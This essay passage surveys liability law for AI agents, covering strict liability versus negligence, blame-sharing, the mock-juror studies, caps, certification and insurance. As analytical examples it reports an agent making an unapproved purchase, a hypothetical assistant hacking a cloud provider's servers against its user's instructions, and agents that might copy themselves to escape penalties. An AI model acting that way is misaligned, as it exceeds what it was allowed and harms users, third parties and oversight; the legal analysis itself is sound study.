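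*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) uses the same rule to argue for leaning towards developer liability, because developers control a system's design, training data and safety measures, while users usually lack the expertise to do much. One of its examples is an early OpenAI agent that spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs in February 2025. The reporter had logged the agent in to his grocery account but never approved a purchase, and OpenAI's safeguards were supposed to require his approval. OpenAI had trained the model and built the product, so the example supports integrator liability at least as well as developer liability.

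### Why a careful company might still have to pay

After using Calabresi's rule to identify a company, lawmakers still have to decide whether it pays for every accident (strict liability) or only for those it carelessly caused (negligence). The economist Steven Shavell compared the two in 1980 and pointed out that the number of accidents depends on how much of an activity people do as well as how carefully they do it.

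Suppose an agent is worth a combined $10 a year per account to the company that sells it and the customer who uses it. Without testing, it costs strangers an average of $20 a year per account. Testing costs $3 and cuts that average to $12.

| Rule | What the company does | Gain to company and customer | Loss to strangers before compensation | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Sells without testing | $10 | $20 | −$10 |
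| Negligence | Tests, then sells | $7 | $12 | −$5 |
| Strict liability | Doesn't sell | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Under a negligence rule, the company tests its product because testing costs less than paying $20 in damages. Once it has tested, it doesn't have to pay for the remaining $12 of harm, so it keeps selling a product that does more harm than good. Under strict liability, it would have to pay the $12, so it would stop selling the product.

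Strict liability can also stop useful products. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) draws on Shavell's work to point out that AI systems may benefit people who never pay for them. If each account also saved other people $8, perhaps because suppliers got their money on time, society would gain $3 per account, but a strictly liable company would still withdraw the agent. Herbosch suggests that insurance schemes or public subsidies could cover part of the harm in such cases. Someone would then have to measure the $8 benefit, which is much harder than counting the losses.

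A business that could recover every loss from its supplier would also have less reason to protect its tokens. The usual remedy is to reduce compensation by the victim's share of the fault, which Herbosch supports.

Herbosch treats everyone who builds the system as a single developer, and favours strict liability for that developer when the system is highly complex. Whoever uses the system would face a more flexible standard, which becomes stricter the more they know about the system's limits. This gives developers a good reason to disclose faults, because each useful warning moves some responsibility to the user. People who never chose to deal with the system could claim against both the developer and the user.

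Law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Another law professor, Anat Lior, thinks the leading developers are often best placed to take primary responsibility, and that companies that host or deploy models should share it when their choices contribute to the harm. She added that courts can sometimes infer fault from the accident itself, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. An agent that pays the same invoice eight times might justify a similar inference.

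### When nobody seems to deserve the blame

Some philosophers doubt that blame can be divided fairly at all. As Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), we usually hold the person using a machine responsible when it works as specified, and the manufacturer when it doesn't. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that machines that keep learning create a "responsibility gap", because nobody can fully predict or control them, so it seems unfair to blame anyone for what they do.

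As with foreseeability, a company can be responsible for taking a risk even if it didn't predict exactly what the agent would do. Members of IMDA's group noted that an agent's degree of autonomy is a design choice. Matthias's argument is stronger when everyone took sensible precautions, because then nobody may deserve blame, though strict liability can still make a company pay.

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), Helen Nissenbaum described a different problem, known as "many hands". When many people contribute to a computer system, each can point to somebody else's contribution, and responsibility becomes so diffuse that nobody accepts it. In response, she recommended clear standards of care and strict liability for defects in consumer software. Having many contributors makes it harder to work out each one's share of responsibility, but it doesn't make any one contribution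 harmless.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human nearest to an automated system can wrongly take the blame, which protects the system and its makers the way a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where staff thought a valve had closed because a light was off. The light showed only whether the control system had signalled the valve to close.

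An employee who approves an agent's payments could be blamed for harm they had little chance of preventing. If the company gave them too little information, time or authority to stop the harm, the company should be responsible for it. But reviewers are sometimes careless, so they should not be excused automatically.

Leibo and colleagues are most worried about agents with no identifiable owner, such as one that earns enough to pay for its own servers after its owner dies. They compare such an agent to a ship, which a court can seize and sell when the owner is out of reach. They suggest the law could treat some agents as limited legal persons that must register and hold capital or insurance to cover damage.

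The capital would matter most, because a judgment against an agent with no money is worthless to the victim. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might copy itself and get new credentials to escape a penalty. For the commercial products that now connect to bank accounts, a company is nearly always identifiable, and making the agent a legal person might only help that company protect its own money from victims' claims.

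### The case of Alice

IMDA's group applied fault-based and strict liability to its hypothetical case of the assistant that breaks into a cloud provider. Company Y built the assistant on another company's model, and Alice uses it. Under Y's terms, users may not use the assistant illegally and remain responsible for its actions, including unexpected ones. Alice gives the assistant a link to a document, stored by a cloud provider, Z, that contains her phone number and card details. Each time she sets a task, she tells the assistant to ask her before it makes a purchase or uses sensitive data that she hasn't already approved.

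One day Alice asks the agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent can't open the document. While Alice sleeps, it hacks into Z's servers. The attack prolongs the outage and exposes customers' files, and some of those customers lose money to identity thieves.

Under a fault-based rule, Z and its customers would have to find somebody who was careless:

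| Party | Possible carelessness | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Didn't train the model well enough to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts, or didn't disclose how often it fails | It couldn't know how Y and Alice would use the model |
| Tool provider | Didn't block the actions that led to the break-in | Its browser tool worked correctly |
| Y, the integrator | Didn't test for illegal shortcuts or build in a reliable approval step | It tested the agent and warned users |
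| Alice, the user | Didn't watch the agent | She told it to ask first |
| Z, the cloud provider | Didn't protect its servers against agents | It took industry-standard precautions |

The tool provider's responsibility might depend on how the agent got in. If it went through a website known to be harmful, the provider could perhaps have blocked that site. Z is a victim, but its customers might sue it, and poor security could reduce its own compensation. The group was unsure whether companies like Z should have to take special measures against agents, such as tests that only humans can pass. That might depend on whether the company knew that agents used its service or wanted them to.

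Y looks the most exposed, because it designed the product and offered it to people who aren't experts. But the missing precaution is harder to identify than in a payment case, where a cap in the payment tool stops an overpayment. A break-in can consist of ordinary-looking web requests, and a list of approved websites would not have helped because it would have included Z's.

The group accepted that the break-in could have happened even if every party had taken reasonable care. In that case, Z and its customers would bear their own losses.

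Under strict liability, they would not have to find a careless party. They would have to prove that a defect in the agent caused their losses, and an agent that commits a crime contrary to its user's instructions looks defective. The group considered making a defined set of companies, such as the developer, the integrator and the operator, liable together from the start. Alice's case has no operator, so Z could claim everything from either the developer or Y, and the two would then settle their shares between themselves. Alice would pay nothing, and the tool provider would probably stay outside the set.

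Members disagreed about whether this would be an improvement. Supporters thought it would compensate victims more reliably, leave the companies to settle the technical argument, and encourage them to build narrower products with better safeguards. Some compared an agent's unexpected behaviour to the escape of something dangerous from a person's land, for which English law has imposed strict liability since *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). Others were reluctant to classify agents as dangerous things.

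Opponents also worried that users would become careless, and that the rule would treat companies that invest in safety the same as those that don't. The second worry is weaker than it looks, because a company that prevents accidents has fewer to pay for. A better objection is that the company's liability would be open-ended. The break-in could expose ten people's files or ten million people's, and Y could hardly set a subscription price that accounts for that range.

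The group therefore discussed limits, such as applying strict liability only to high-risk uses or consumer products, capping the amount, or covering only victims within one or two steps of the agent. A one-step limit would fit Alice's case badly, because Z could claim but its customers, who did the least to cause the accident, might not be able to.

### Sharing a $100,000 loss when one company is insolvent

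Suppose an agent causes a stranger a single loss of $100,000. A court finds the developer 30% responsible, the integrator 50% and the operator 20%, but the integrator is insolvent and can pay nothing.

Under several-only liability, each company owes only its own share, so the victim collects $30,000 from the developer and $20,000 from the operator, and loses the other $50,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim can claim the full $100,000 from either solvent company. That company can then recover shares from the others, but it can't collect the insolvent integrator's $50,000, so a further rule is needed to determine who bears that loss.

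Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, found that American law usually divides an insolvent party's share in proportion to the remaining parties' fault. In a 1983 California case, two solvent defendants with 10% and 40% of the fault ended up with 20% and 80% of the loss. Here, the developer and the operator would split the $50,000 in the ratio 30 to 20:

| Rule | Victim receives | Developer pays | Operator pays |
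|---|---|---|---|
| Several only | $50,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| Joint and several; operator pays first and no one shares the shortfall | $100,000 | $30,000 | $70,000 |
| Joint and several; developer pays first and no one shares the shortfall | $100,000 | $80,000 | $20,000 |
| Joint and several; proportional split of the shortfall | $100,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 |

Sharing the shortfall in proportion to fault is better than leaving it with whichever company the victim sued. Under the second approach, a business with 20% of the fault could bear 70% of the loss.

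Some US states make a defendant jointly liable only if its share of the fault passes a threshold, such as 51%. No company passes that threshold here, so the rule wouldn't help this victim. Even a 50% threshold would make only the insolvent integrator jointly liable. When responsibility is spread over a long chain of companies, threshold rules often have the same effect as several-only liability.

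Joint liability can be harsh on a company that did little wrong. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a wealthy defendant with 1% of the fault that has to pay $99,000 of a $100,000 loss, while the victim, who was also 1% at fault, bears the other $1,000. But if that defendant doesn't pay, the victim bears nearly the whole loss. The developer and the operator could also have protected themselves by insisting on proof of insurance when they chose to do business with the integrator, which a stranger could not have done.

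The victim's own fault can matter even more than a company's insolvency. Haykel counts five US jurisdictions, including Maryland and Virginia, where a victim who is even 1% at fault generally recovers nothing. Another 12 states reduce compensation in proportion to the victim's fault, however large it is. In 33 states, victims recover nothing once their fault reaches a threshold. A victim who is exactly half at fault for a $100,000 loss would get nothing in ten of those states and could get $50,000 in the other 23. A company that supplies an agent therefore has a strong reason to argue that the user's instructions make the user half responsible for the loss.

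### Where mock jurors move the blame

American juries often decide these percentages, and some jurors may want to give a share to the AI system itself. Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens to that share when jurors learn that an AI system can't legally be at fault. In their November 2026 study, 199 US adults with university degrees each judged two of four imaginary incidents: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data.

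In the first round, participants divided fault among the victim, the AI user, the company that deployed the AI system, and the system itself. About 36% gave the system some of the blame in at least one case. The researchers then explained that the system wasn't a legal person and had participants divide the fault again without it. Three people who had given identical answers about the manuscript made very different changes:

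| | Victim | AI company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One moved the system's share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| One scaled up everybody's share | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| One moved blame towards the victim and the user | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for blame that moves from the system to the victim or the user. Blame leaked in 71 of 97 answers (73%) if the company should absorb the system's whole share, and in 26 of 95 (27%) if everybody's share should grow in proportion. The lower figure is better evidence of a bias against victims and users, because the higher one counts people who kept the original proportions. Both figures count answers, not the money that would change hands. In the last row of the table, the victim of a $100,000 loss would receive $75,000 instead of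 $90,000 in a state that deducts the victim's share.

Under the broader measure, blame shifted to the user in 48 answers and to the victim in 40. This fits Elish's account of blame falling on the nearest human. California's ban on blaming an AI system's autonomy might not prevent this, because a juror who can't blame the system may still blame the person who used it.

In the last round, participants saw how their percentages would affect what each party paid or received. Most learned about a rule with a threshold, such as one under which a victim with half the fault gets nothing. Learning about such a rule increased the share of answers on the side of the threshold that favoured the victim by an estimated 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). Only 10 of 258 answers crossed a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among people who hadn't learned about one. One participant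 cut the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, which preserved the compensation, and gave essentially the same reasons as before.

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI carelessly. They argue that jurors are unlikely to invent fault just to reach a defendant with money. Their results are consistent with this but don't rule out a moderate effect, since the interval for the rule with a 51% threshold ran from −1.3 to 14.9 points. The participants also decided alone, without lawyers or other jurors to persuade them. The study treated the AI company as one party, so it provides no evidence on how jurors would divide fault between a developer and an integrator.

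Joint liability doesn't help when the blame moves only to the victim, as it did in 23 answers. American courts already avoid a similar problem with human employees by adding the employee's share of the blame to the employer's. In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), a Pennsylvania court added an employee's 19% to the employer's 45%, which took the employer past the state's 60% threshold for joint liability. A legislature could likewise let jurors assign an AI system a share and have courts add it to the share of the company that supplied the system. This would be simple to apply, but it assumes the company should answer for everything jurors blame on the system.

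### Limits on disclaimers, and who pays first

Y's disclaimer might count against Alice, but it can't bind Z, which never agreed to it. Restrictions on disclaimers would therefore mainly help customers. IMDA's group did not agree on the limits of disclaimers, but it thought they should explain what an agent can and can't do in language that users understand. A sensible rule would let a company rely only on specific warnings, since only those help customers take precautions. Some companies would then raise prices or offer narrower products, which may be reasonable for software that can spend a customer's money.

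Customers would still have to prove fault. Haykel suggests presuming the developer liable if the victim shows that an agent departed from published reliability methods or good industry practice. The developer could avoid liability by proving that it followed the applicable standards or, where none exist, took reasonable precautions. This would help victims who can't see inside the system, but only once the industry has standards clear enough to judge an agent against.

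Another option is to make one company pay the victim first and recover shares from the others later. IMDA's group suggested choosing that company by its finances or its closeness to the victim, and warned that the choice would be complicated. The integrator is often the natural candidate, because it knows both the model's supplier and the customer. In the $100,000 example, however, the victim would then have to claim from the insolvent company. The scheme needs a company that can certainly pay, or a fund that pays if the company doesn't. The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays victims of oil spills when the responsible party can't or won't, and then tries to recover the money.

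### Caps and certified agents

Capped strict liability would make a company's exposure easier to insure, but a low cap could leave victims with very little. Suppose the cap is $1 million per accident and a leak costs 10,000 people $500 each. Their losses total $5 million, but each would receive only $100. The company would also have no financial reason to stop a $1 million accident from becoming a $5 million one.

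Keeping ordinary negligence claims for losses above the cap would largely solve this. The victims would get the first $1 million without proving fault and could claim the rest from a careless company. The Montreal Convention of 1999 has a similar system for injured air passengers. An airline is liable up to a fixed amount per passenger even if it wasn't negligent, but it can avoid paying more by proving that it wasn't.

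Legislators have also considered protecting developers from lawsuits if they accept outside checks. Haykel describes two bills from 2025. California's SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against claims for injury and property damage. The federal RISE Act would have protected developers from liability for errors when licensed professionals used their systems, as long as the developers published enough information about those systems. Under the RISE Act, an accountant whose agent emptied a client's account could have carried full responsibility for a model fault that only the developer could fix, which is very close to what Elish warned about.

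Haykel doubts private certification would be reliable enough to justify immunity. Certifiers need developers as clients, so they may compete by being lenient, and a new model can make an audit obsolete within weeks. He suggests a narrower version in which customers who chose a certified agent give up some claims but strangers keep theirs. This is fairer to strangers, who never accepted the risk, but hard to justify for consumers who had no real chance to judge the certificate.

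In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) propose giving certified agents access instead of immunity. A website or bank could not refuse a certified agent merely because it was automated, but could suspend one that broke the rules. To be certified, an agent would need clear authorisation from the user, reliable logs, limits on the data it collects, and a way for the user to end its access.

Zhang and Xu would assign responsibility for each risk to whoever can best prevent or control it. The agent's supplier would be responsible for actions beyond what the user authorised and for missing logs. The account provider would be responsible for weak basic security and for arbitrarily excluding certified agents. Account holders would be responsible if they gave fraudulent instructions or knowingly overrode required warnings, and certifiers if they were grossly negligent.

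Choosing a certifier would be difficult. A bank knows its own systems but may want to exclude agents that move deposits to competitors. A government agency has no such conflict of interest but may update its rules too slowly. Zhang and Xu prefer independent certifiers under public supervision when the account provider competes with the agent's supplier, though they recognise that companies could capture those certifiers too.

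The researchers' simulations favour certification, mainly because it encourages investment in agents. In their shopping example, investment accounts for $3.73 billion of the yearly benefit and lower risk for only $0.05 billion. They chose the values to illustrate the model, so the results aren't evidence that certification would make agents safer. Access is still a better reward for certification than immunity, because it leaves victims of certified agents able to claim compensation.

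### Insurance when insurers exclude AI

Compulsory insurance could give victims much of the protection that joint liability provides. If the integrator in the $100,000 example had a policy that covered its $50,000 share, the victim would be fully compensated even under a several-only rule, and the other two companies would not have to pay the integrator's share. Zhang and Xu suggest requiring suppliers of high-risk agents to buy insurance or deposit a bond before they get a certificate.

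Ordinary business insurance may not cover losses caused by an AI agent. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI claims from general liability policies. These policies mainly cover injury and property damage, so many would not have paid for a misdirected transfer anyway, and a company would also need to check its professional, cyber and crime policies. A law that required only "liability insurance" could leave an agent's victim uncompensated even if the integrator was insured.

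Insurers have reasons for caution. Haykel notes that they lack the accident data to price policies for agents, which people use in many different settings. Losses may also occur together, because one fault in a popular model can affect thousands of policyholders on the same day, whereas house fires don't usually affect most of an insurer's customers at once.

Voluntary schemes can also lose their safest members if they charge everyone the same price. Suppose 50 companies with safe agents each expect to cause $1,000 of losses a year, and 50 with risky agents each expect to cause $9,000. Charging everyone the average of $5,000 is a bad deal for the safe companies, and if they leave, the scheme has to charge the rest $9,000. Compulsory membership keeps the safe companies in, but at a flat price they subsidise the risky ones, so the price should depend on each company's record and precautions.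 This also gives members a reason to prevent accidents instead of relying on the insurer to pay for them.

Haykel also considers no-fault funds, which pay victims without deciding who was careless. The industry-funded US vaccine injury programme has paid out more than $4 billion since the 1980s. He suggests starting with a small trial for financial agents that covers unauthorised transactions above a minimum amount. These losses are easier to measure than most harm from AI, and the trial would produce some of the accident data that insurers need. The fund should recover the money from any company that was at fault, since otherwise careful companies would keep paying for losses caused by careless ones.
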